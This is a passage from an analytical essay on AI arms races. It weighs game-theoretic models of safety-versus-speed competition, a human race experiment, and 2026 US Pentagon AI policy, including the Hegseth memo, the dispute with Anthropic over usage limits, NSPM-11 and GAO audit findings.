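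In this model, the team that is ahead from the start causes any disaster. That team isn't reckless, and it would take more care if it could trust its rival not to take advantage. The danger is greatest when the gap between the teams is small. With a gap of 0.05 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 95%.

### Why ignorance can be safer

Armstrong and colleagues compare three states of knowledge. If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, every team chooses the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and now it wins less safely, which costs ε/n. The two balance when

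s = µ/(en), or 1 if that is greater than 1.

If each team knows only its own capability x, the answer is

s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1

so weak teams take more risks than strong ones. If all capabilities are public, the winner's safety depends on the gap between the top two teams, as in the example above. The table applies the paper's formulas to µ = 2 and gives the chance of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities that the teams might turn out to have.

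| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. More teams usually raise it, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. For example, at µ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

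In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own, because they prepare for an average race. Once they know more, some races turn out to be close, and in those the leader risks losing if it is careful. The risk is usually higher when teams know everyone's capability than when each knows only its own, though this can reverse when µ and enmity are both low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, for example, the risk is 67% if all capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own.

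On average, no team gains from cutting corners on safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* calculates each team's expected payoff by adding its 1/n chance of winning to its reduced share of the benefit when another team wins, then multiplying the sum by the average safety level. Two bitter enemies with public capabilities and µ = 2 can each expect 0.29. If both were completely careful, the same team would still win, and each could expect 0.5.

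The model does not show that governments should hide their AI capabilities from each other. Its ignorant teams don't guess who is ahead, but real governments do, and they often guess wrong. A leader with a true lead of 0.5 who believes that it is 0.05 will act as if the race were close, and with an enmity of 1 it will accept a 95% chance of disaster when a 50% chance would have kept it ahead. Such mistakes are easy to make because, as Rendall and colleagues note, assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and frequently inaccurate.

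### States that learn about each other

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between states rather than research teams. The states are racing to implement a powerful military technology that could cause a disaster affecting all of them, and each must trade safety against performance. The paper compares the same three levels of knowledge, but it also varies how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises a state's chance of victory. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, any lead guarantees victory.

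They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Something similar happens in the simpler model when the teams have no information, because a team's chance of winning rises by 1/µ for each unit of safety it gives up. For two teams that are bitter enemies, halving µ from 1 to 0.5 doubles that gain and halves the safety level from 50% to 25%.

They also find that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close compete harder. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas show how large these effects can be. If µ = 1 and e = 1, two ignorant teams face a 50% risk. Learning that the gap is 0.8 lowers the risk to 20%, but learning that it is 0.05 raises it to 95%. Small gaps are more common than large ones in this model, so learning the gap raises the risk three times out of four. Openness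 is much more attractive if one country really is far ahead and both sides can be convinced of it.

A lead can also change during a race. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe model states that gain knowledge over time and choose in each period whether to use a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state waits unless it catches up with the leader. If they are bitter enemies and the state behind is close enough to have a chance of winning, it uses the technology before understanding it well. In that case, the shared danger falls if it catches up.

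Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. A runner who is hopelessly behind gives up, and two who are level have little reason to cheat if they might be caught. The danger comes from a runner who can still win, but only by taking a shortcut. An experiment with human players, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), had similar results, although its main findings came from exploratory analysis.

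This partly contradicts Armstrong and colleagues, who argue that a close race is more dangerous. The disagreement matters for policy because an American lead over China could calm both sides or make China desperate, depending on the size of the lead and how much each side fears the other.

### Whether a bigger disaster deters anyone

People who know that a race could destroy them might be expected to slow down. Two recent models give what look like opposite answers.

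Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, has two states that could each deploy AGI. He thinks the same reasoning could plausibly apply to autonomous weapons. The technology is worth V if it works, which it does with probability π. Deploying it costs I. If it fails, both states suffer a loss of D, whichever of them deployed it. The follower gets a share S of the value if it works. The payoffs are therefore

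leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state prefers to lead if the first is larger than the second. The disaster term, (1 − π)D, is in both, so it cancels, and the state deploys whenever

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

If V = 60, D = 100, I = 10, π = 0.5 and S = 0, the threshold is 20, so both states want to deploy first. The leader's expected payoff is 30 − 50 − 10 = −30, which is still better than the follower's −50. If neither deployed, both would get 0.

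Tan calls this the "suicide region", where states deploy although they expect to be worse off than if nobody had. A state without a rival would deploy only if V were above 120, so with these numbers the region runs from V = 20 to V = 120. If D were 1,000, it would run from 20 to 1,020. A larger disaster widens the region but doesn't change the point at which states start to race.

The danger grows if a state thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose it believes that its own system would work with probability 60% and its rival's with probability 50%. Leading then cuts the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth 10 when D is 100. That fully offsets what the state loses by deploying, so it would deploy even if the technology were worth nothing to it. The larger D is, the stronger this motive becomes. Both governments can easily believe they are the more careful one,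 though they can't both be right.

The size of the disaster cancels out of the calculation, but its probability still affects the threshold. If the chance of success fell from 50% to 10%, the threshold would rise from 20 to 100, and a prize of 60 would no longer be worth racing for. This weakens Tan's prediction that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would fail to slow the race, because such an accident would probably make leaders think both that AI was more likely to fail and that failure would be worse.

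Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. They model two profit-making firms, but think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can set its speed anywhere between zero and a maximum at any time. Knowledge about safety advances steadily at a fraction g of the maximum speed. Only when the leading firm's technology is ahead of that knowledge do both firms risk a disaster, which would end their profits for good. The risk can grow as the gap between technology and safety knowledge widens.

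At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. If the risk of disaster per year while racing is h (strictly a rate, which the authors calculate so as to summarise the whole race), there are three cases:

- If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they cannot keep up an agreement to go slowly.
- If h is between that and (1 − g)α, they might race or go slowly, and either would be stable.
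- If h is above (1 − g)α, going slowly is stable and a policy of racing whatever happens is not.

The cutoffs come from comparing what the risk costs a firm with what it gains by racing. When both firms race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than when both keep pace with safety. If the risk costs them less than that, both would rather race. A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α. If the risk costs more than that, a leader on the edge of safety would do better to slow down for a while even if its rival never did.

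"High risk" therefore means high compared with the reward for speed. In one example, Fudenberg and Koh use α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. If time is in years, these are yearly disaster chances of 39% and 63%. But an α of 2 also means that a firm that raced while its rival stood still would multiply its profits by seven in a year. If α and β were a tenth as large, the cutoffs would be about 5% and 10% a year.

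When the firms go slowly, however, the leader has to wait while its rival draws level, which a government that wants a permanent lead would hate. And if the technology is already far ahead of safety, the leader may keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and be dangerous in itself.

### The assumption that separates them

In both models, a disaster would hurt both sides and being ahead is rewarded, but the models differ on whether one side can reduce the risk by waiting. In Tan's model it can't, because the rival deploys anyway and its system is just as likely to fail. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk depends on how far the leader's progress has outpaced safety, so a leader who pauses makes both sides safer, and the rival can see the pause and respond to it.

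A small change to Tan's example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that waiting gives safety researchers more time, so that whatever the rival eventually deploys will work with probability q instead of π. With S = 0, the advantage of leading becomes

πV − I − (q − π)D

and D no longer cancels. With the earlier numbers, this is 20 − 100(q − 0.5), so a state does better to wait if q is above 70%. If D is 1,000, it does better to wait if q is only above 52%. A bigger disaster now deters racing, as common sense says it should.

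Tan's paper makes much the same point. He says nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that holds back can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. He also accepts that a leader who knew a rival could not deploy for a long time would become careful again. He discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first, much as in the stag hunt. He replies that they describe the choice before a race begins, while he describes a race already under way.

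Which model fits depends on the danger. In a flash war, one side could reduce the shared risk by keeping its own responses slow, though it might then lose a battle. If the danger is a superintelligent system that a rival is about to release, holding back does little good unless it persuades the rival to hold back too. An ordinary faulty drone fits neither model very well, because much of the harm falls on the army that uses it. Even in Tan's model, harm that falls only on the leader deters it from going first.

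For both firms to keep waiting, each must also be able to find out soon enough if the other speeds up. In another version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm can hide its progress for a fixed time. A firm that secretly speeds up builds a lead before its rival can react, so a longer delay makes cheating more attractive. With the lower rates above, a constant risk of 8% a year, and firms that discount future profits at 30% a year, both firms can stay slow as long as neither can hide its progress for more than about three and a half years. If the risk is 6% a year, the limit is about ten months.

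This result concerns different information from the finding that ignorance is safest, so the two need not conflict. Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once, so learning that the race is close can only push them towards taking risks. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep choosing, so each can use what it learns to punish a rival that cheats. An inspector could therefore make a race worse by revealing who is ahead, but could help to prevent one by revealing that somebody has just sped up. In practice, the same inspector would probably find out both.

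Good information is not always enough, though. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier 2026 paper by the same two economists, models firms that cannot start again once they stop. Competition pushes these firms up to a specific level of danger even when they see everything immediately, and further when information reaches them more slowly.

### Splitting up the incentive to race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much of the hurry comes from each motive. His model has three AI labs during a "takeoff period", in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human scientists in every field. He asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a lab accepted it. For a racing lab with his baseline numbers, the answer is 8.3% a month. (A reduction of 1% here means 0.01 off the total hazard, which is not quite the same as one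 percentage point off the probability.) It has three parts:

- 0.25% is ordinary impatience, since a reward next month is worth slightly less than one today.
- 0.50% arises because each lab counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds.
- 7.5% is the contest, because arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of taking the prize from its rivals.

If one rule covered all three labs, impatience would be their only reason to hurry, and they would accept any month of delay that reduced the danger by more than 0.25%. Without such a rule, the modeled race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The best common rule lengthens it to 69 months and lowers the chance to 6%.

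It is tempting to conclude that the contest causes 90% of the danger. It does account for 91% of the difference between 75% and 6% if Gan removes it first. But the share depends heavily on the order:

| What still drives the labs, besides impatience | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| The contest and the uncounted danger to others | 75% |
| The uncounted danger to others only | 12% |
| The contest only | 33% |
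| Neither | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 63 points, or 91%, of the 69-point total drop from making both changes. If Gan makes the labs count all the danger first, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for 27 points, or 39% of the total. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two motives multiply each other. A lab that ignores most of the danger will risk far more for the same prize.

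These numbers are illustrative. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and if Gan starts from 25% instead, the contest's average share falls to 44%. He also assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that result. The contest's share therefore covers everything that impatience and the uncounted danger can't explain, which might include national pride or error.

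The split is still useful for thinking about governments. A treaty that shared the benefits of AI would weaken the contest, while one that made states pay for harm abroad would lead them to take more of the danger into account. Gan's table suggests that either could help a good deal by itself. Tan also argues for sharing the prize. In his example with D = 100, the follower would have to receive about 45% of the value before states waited as long as their joint interest required. He also proposes that anyone deploying a system should post a deposit, which they would lose if it lacked a safety certificate, but this would require a body able to collect deposits from the United States and China.

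Competitors can offset some of the benefit of safety research by taking more risks. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept to their old speed. But they speed up because each step is now safer, so the risk falls only to 66%. Stafford and colleagues find that this effect can be strong enough to increase the total danger, especially between mild rivals, because states are more willing to use riskier versions of a technology when it becomes safer. Past a certain level of safety, though, further improvements reduce the risk.

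Sharing the technology itself might do more. Gan calculates that labs would slow to the common pace if each published its discoveries immediately, because none could get ahead. He admits that real releases fall well short of this and would also reach foreign rivals. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model a deal between two states in which the leader shares some discoveries and the state behind it gives up a dangerous kind of technology. The deal needs no outside enforcer, but whether it can hold depends on the size of the gap between the two states.

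### How large the prize is

All these results depend on a large reward for being ahead. Tan assumes that the winner of the AGI race will dominate its rival in every field, so that S is close to zero. That may be true of superintelligence. Even there, though, Rendall and colleagues cite some analysts who think espionage would make any lead short-lived, and others who point out that brilliant ideas must still get through procurement and production.

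It is much harder to believe that the first side to develop better drones would take all the value. If the follower soon copied what worked and ended up with 40% of the value, the prize needed to start a race in Tan's model would rise from 20 to 100, so a prize of 60 would not start one. In Gan's model, halving how much an early arrival improves a lab's chances lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. The models therefore give less reason to fear a race for current military AI than a race for superintelligence. But a state at war may still value a short lead highly, since a six-month lead can decide a war that ends in five months.

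The prize that leaders expect also matters in the models, and it may be much larger than the one they would get. A minister who has heard often enough that whoever wins in AI wins everything will assume that S is zero, whatever the evidence.

### Who does the choosing

The models treat each state as a single player with one set of preferences. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* objects that military planners, intelligence analysts, scientists and political leaders judge uncertainty differently even within one government. In Armstrong and colleagues' example with a gap of 0.2, a leader whose enmity is 1 would accept an 80% chance of disaster and one whose enmity is 0.5 would accept 60%. The risk a state takes may therefore depend a great deal on who takes part in the decision.

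The people who decide may also not bear the consequences. A contractor gets paid when it delivers and a general gets promoted for fielding a system on time, but neither suffers much more than anyone else if the system later starts a war. Gan's point about labs that count only their share of the danger applies inside a government as well. Incentives can also make officials too cautious, since a testing office gets blamed for accidents and gets little credit for victories.

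Stafford and colleagues begin their paper with the Manhattan Project, whose physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Their calculations had largely ruled this out, but some doubt remained until the test in July 1945. The paper attributes the decision to go ahead partly to American fear of a German bomb, yet Germany had surrendered in May. The programme continued without the rival that had started the race, though the war with Japan was not over. A model with two players and one motive each would have predicted at least a pause.

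### Whether a safer weapon is a worse one

For weapons, the most important assumption is that safety trades off against speed. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each unit of safety lowers the score by one unit. But in a LessWrong discussion listed under *ai arms race*, a reader objected to Armstrong that teams would need to be safe in at least some respects to be effective in the real world. Horowitz and Kahn's argument that armed forces need proof that a weapon works is a stronger version of this objection.

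Safety work can also improve performance, and this is easy to add to the model. If the improvement offsets half of the score a team loses to safety, each unit of safety lowers its score by only half a unit. A gap of 0.2 then protects the leader as well as a gap of 0.4 did before, and at an enmity of 1 the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 60%. If the improvement offsets four-fifths of the loss, the chance falls to zero. If safety doesn't lower the score at all, competition gives teams no reason to skimp on it.

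This objection is a good one when faults are common. An army gains an advantage by fixing a drone that fails on one flight in five. But ordinary testing can miss rare failures. Suppose a drone attacks the wrong target once in 10,000 missions. In 300 test flights, engineers would have about a 3% chance of seeing this happen, and they would need about 30,000 flights for a 95% chance. If the U.S. Army used each of its planned 340,000 small drones once, it could expect 34 such attacks.

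The army would also have little military reason to look for the fault, because the drone would still work 99.99% of the time. Delaying it for a year to reach 99.999% would make no visible difference in battle, even if one of those 34 attacks hit a Chinese warship during a crisis. So the trade-off is much stronger for rare failures that could start a war than for failures that happen every week. Simulations can run millions of flights cheaply, but only in conditions that somebody has thought of, and testers usually don't have the enemy's software.

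Safety improves with time, because each year of use reveals more faults. Stafford and colleagues quote the researchers Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, who expect the riskiest period to come just after AI makes a new capability possible, because errors are relatively likely during a "break-in period". A race encourages states to field weapons during that period.

Stafford and colleagues accept that the design which gives a state the greatest advantage may also reduce some shared risks, but they reply that there will often still be a trade-off between advantage and other shared risks. Their best example is President Eisenhower's decision to let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, because they might not be able to reach him in time. He knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" could then start a nuclear war. Testing the bombs could not have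 reduced that risk, because it came from who had authority to use them and not from faulty equipment.

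## Whether competition has lowered safety in practice

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how real people behave in a race, rather than the calculating players assumed in models. They recruited several hundred people online, put them in pairs and told each one to run a company racing their partner's to develop a technology. They report the results in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

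### A race between strangers

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Depending on the rival's choice, Unsafe also earned 2 or 2.4 points each round, while Safe earned 0.6 or 1. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending at each further round, so players could expect about nine. The company that had gone furthest won 100 points, and tied companies split the prize.

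Choosing Unsafe also raised a player's chance of a setback, which would wipe out everything the player had earned. That chance was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Under the 60% maximum, a player who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a 20% risk. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful under the 90% maximum than under the 60% one, and that players' general appetite for risk would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. Players did choose Unsafe more often in the 10% version, which the researchers added later, so the size of the risk had some effect.

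The payoffs may explain why players behaved so similarly under the 60% and 90% maximum risks. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who does the same earns 9 points plus half the prize, for a total of 59. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins outright and earns 110.4 points, but risks losing everything. That risk is 10% under the 90% maximum and about 7% under the 60% maximum, so the average payoffs are 99 and 103 points. Both are much better than 59, so a player who meant to take only small risks had little reason to treat the two versions differently.

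In an exploratory analysis of 338 players, people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the main analysis, a rival's Unsafe choice raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by 80 to 90% for a player who had chosen Safe in the previous round and was in an average position. But when the researchers used the type of analysis they had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more aggressive than others, the increase was about a third and fell just short of statistical significance.

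The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for the player's first choice of the game. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival had not, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often.

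The experiment also can't show that competition made anyone less careful, because it had no comparison group of people playing alone. A setback ruined the player who had taken the risk but didn't harm the other, whereas a flash war would hurt both sides. And the players were individuals at their computers, without ministers pressing them to hurry or test engineers and lawyers slowing them down.

### "Speed Wins"

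On 9 January 2026, Hegseth signed a six-page AI strategy for the Department of War (2026). Under the heading "Speed Wins", he judged that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and he repeated this judgement in his speech at SpaceX three days later. In the passage on responsible AI, he discussed political bias in AI models and companies that limit how the armed forces may use them, but he did not mention accidents.

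Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. He told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". The department would measure how quickly AI systems were deployed, how much people used them, and what they did for the mission, and would base future funding mainly on the last two. The unclassified text of his orders includes no matching measure of failures or near misses, so managers whose budgets depend on usage have little reason to look for faults.

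Thirty days may be plenty for a model that summarises emails, but it is very short for one that helps to plan an attack. Testers would have to run 1,000 trials a day for the whole month to reach the 30,000 or so needed to be fairly sure of catching a one-in-10,000 fault, and they would have to start again when the next model came out. The next model might have fewer faults, though, and one of Hegseth's seven priority projects, Ender's Foundry, is meant to produce better simulations, which testers could use.

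Hegseth repeatedly calls military AI a race, but the unclassified text of his memorandum never names China or Russia. He writes that American companies' innovation is fuelling the race, and that the United States already leads its adversaries in adopting military AI. The memorandum is therefore poor evidence that any particular Chinese advance made the Pentagon less careful. It suggests that the Pentagon was afraid of missing out on what American companies already sell.

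The revised American targeting doctrine has a clearer link to rivals. According to *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах*, an article on the Russian news site Life.ru, the officers who wrote the doctrine argued that the speed of future combat and their adversaries' progress in AI might require American forces to start using fully autonomous systems. A Russian site is not an ideal source for an American military document, and "might require" is a forecast, not an order. Still, a race would lower safety in this way, because officers who would otherwise keep a person in charge plan to stop doing so when they expect the enemy to stop first.

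### Anthropic and the right to say no

In the same memorandum, Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic's contract conflicted with this language because it barred the Pentagon from using the company's models in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. According to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Anthropic refused to drop these two limits, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. The two sides went to court.

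The first limit was partly about safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued in February 2026 that the most advanced models were not yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could answer that elected governments, not companies, should decide how to fight wars, and that its own rules already restricted such weapons. Both arguments are reasonable. But when a supplier loses the right to refuse, one fewer group can stop a bad idea, and in this case that group knew the model best.

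Military rivalry explains little of this. Hegseth put the lawful-use order under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", next to a complaint about diversity programmes. The Pentagon was also prepared to lose one of the country's best AI suppliers to win the argument, which would be unlikely to help it in a race. Horowitz asks how the United States would benefit from that.

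Commercial competition probably did more to lower safety. A buyer with several suppliers can drop the one that insists on limits, so limits last only if every supplier insists on them.

### NSPM-11

On 5 June 2026 President Trump took the Pentagon's side in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his AI policy, although agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. He also wanted guarantees that no company could, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or significantly change an AI system that soldiers depend on.

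This last demand makes sense for a commander, who does not want his software to stop working in the middle of a battle because someone at the company that built it objects. But if a model turns out to have a serious fault, the company may be the first to notice, and it would have to wait for permission to fix it.

Trump also asked for substantial safety measures. He said military AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. Officials had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. He also ordered a plan that should include a test range for military and intelligence AI, if Congress pays for it.

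Readers disagreed about what this amounts to. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from cautious governance to fast adoption. The privacy group EPIC was harsher, titling its piece *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Horowitz found "more continuity than change" in the policy itself, but doubted that anyone would trust this White House to carry out the responsible parts. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thought the administration was treating both speed and safeguards as requirements. Horowitz's distinction is the most useful, because the text is fairly careful and the doubts are about the people who will apply it.

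A more concrete loss may have come when Trump rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject and its associated guidance. The rescinded guidance presumably includes a framework that barred agencies from using AI to remove people from the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Congress had endorsed a similar principle in a defence law in December 2024, so the policy survives, but officials may no longer have a direct order to follow it.

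Trump wrote that America's competitors were using military AI with little regard for human oversight while earlier bureaucracy had held America back. The public text gives no evidence for his claim about the competitors.

### What the auditors found

For a report published on 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten said their project's requirements were not in line with the department's six principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

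Six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their systems in the field, which shows that their teams had at least looked for them. The other four may deserve more worry. Most of the teams had taken at least first steps towards following the principles, which date from a 2021 memorandum and are not binding. Some of the projects were still at an early stage.

The office that helps teach these principles had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) also reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were unfinished in April. A council for sharing advice did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. During that gap, officials in four parts of the department had problems that their colleagues might have helped them solve.

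Some of this neglect predates Hegseth's push for speed. The council stopped meeting while Biden was still president, and officials blamed other work, such as writing guidance on generative AI. The empty posts are more closely connected to the push. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved its chief AI office to a different part of the department to "drive AI adoption", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Officials later told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the posts while the office was restructuring. So a reorganisation meant to speed up AI adoption helped keep the safety staff short, perhaps unintentionally.

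The GAO's findings do not show that American military AI has become less safe. A single survey can't reveal a decline, ten selected projects can't represent 300, and the auditors examined procedures rather than accidents. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the GAO believes responsible practices help the department adopt AI faster. If so, safety and speed are not at odds here, and the Pentagon is neglecting something that would help it win. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage. It had done neither by 22 October, but the report had come out only eight days earlier.

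### Rules that still slow the Pentagon down

The strongest American restriction on autonomous weapons is still Directive 3000.09. Besides the review by senior officials, it requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator. Engineers must test the system again if they change its software or if it changes itself through machine learning.

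In NSPM-11, Trump gave the department until 3 September 2026 to update the 2023 rules, which apply until a new version replaces them. The law firm Crowell & Moring thought the update could signal a major change in policy (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 version, had expected an update anyway and thought it sensible in principle, depending on what it contained.

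Under the retesting rule, a weapon that received new software every 30 days would be in testing much of the time unless somebody waived the rule. Hegseth's team for waiving rules could in principle do that, because the directive does not come from Congress, but no public report shows that it has.

Officials do sometimes stop a programme that goes wrong. In August 2025, Reuters reported on two accidents during tests of the U.S. Navy's drone boats. In one, a boat stalled and another ran into it and over its deck. In the other, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with one of the companies that supplied the boats' software. The drone boats were part of the effort to match China's numbers, so the pause is decent evidence that officials will accept a delay even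 in a race, at least when the failures are obvious.

An older case suggests that not having a rival helps safety. In the 1980s the US Navy had an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile that could search for a target beyond the horizon. Officers were reluctant to rely on it, partly because it might attack the wrong ship. The Navy withdrew it in the early 1990s, once the Soviet fleet was no longer much of a threat.

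New rules in the autumn of 2026 give mixed evidence on whether competition has lowered safety. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September. It requires developers to treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must approve any change that AI makes to safety-critical functions. The Pentagon introduced this safeguard during its campaign for speed.

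Three weeks later Hegseth signed a memorandum on defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must now weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and that legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than ten days. The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same purpose unless a material change creates a new risk. The department said that none of this allowed anyone to compromise safety, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

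Most of those changes are sensible. Repeating the same review helps nobody, and a base without defences against drones is also unsafe. But an official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to a task force, and the published summaries mention no such duty for approvals. That will probably lead to more approvals, including some bad ones. The hurry also has little to do with a race in AI, since the drones that threaten American bases are often cheap ones that almost anyone could fly.

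Independent testing has weakened the most. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 people to 46. Congress had created the office in the 1980s so that the armed services would not be the only judges of their own weapons. Hegseth called the eliminated work redundant and said the cuts would help get weapons to soldiers faster.

On 30 September 2026 he ordered preparations for an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, with a new way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate bill would set up a similar command and give it authority over operational tests, so the officers who most wanted the weapons would help decide whether they had passed.

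### One rival, two administrations

Hegseth and Trump cite the race to justify much of this. But to show that rivalry caused a change, we would need some sign that officials would otherwise have kept the safeguard. A rival's advance shortly before the change would suggest a link. The closest example is the Beijing parade, which preceded the early start of drone production in Ohio, but there is no public evidence that anybody skipped a test to start early.

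A rough comparison of the last two administrations suggests that rivalry with China alone does not determine how careful the Pentagon is. Both regarded China as the main military competitor. Biden's officials launched Replicator in response, but they also kept a senior review for autonomous weapons in 2023 and prohibited some uses of AI in 2024. Trump's officials called such rules bureaucracy.

The comparison is far from perfect. China's forces grew in the meantime, and commercial AI improved enormously, so the second administration had more to gain from moving fast. Its officials may also sincerely believe that the race is closer than their predecessors did. But the simplest explanation is that the leaders' general views on regulation account for much of the difference. Rivalry made those views easier to defend, because anyone who objects to dropping a test can be accused of helping China.

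### The missing Chinese and Russian evidence

No independent body publishes audits of the Chinese military's AI projects, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO) does for the Pentagon's. The Chinese government also has not published a counterpart to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 that outsiders could measure its conduct against. Nobody outside China knows whether its army has a responsible-AI office like the Pentagon's, whose staff size is public.

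Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for a 2024 study and found defence experts who doubted that their country's military AI was reliable enough and complained about poor data and weak testing. The articles don't show whether such concerns have ever led a general to delay a weapon, or whether American progress has made generals less willing to do so.

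The gap in the evidence is itself dangerous. Trump may be right that America's competitors care little about human oversight, but he may also be assuming the worst where evidence is missing, and Chinese officials who read Hegseth's memorandum could easily draw the same conclusion about Americans. If people copy the risks their rivals take, as the players in the experiment seemed to do, they may also copy risks they only imagine their rivals are taking.

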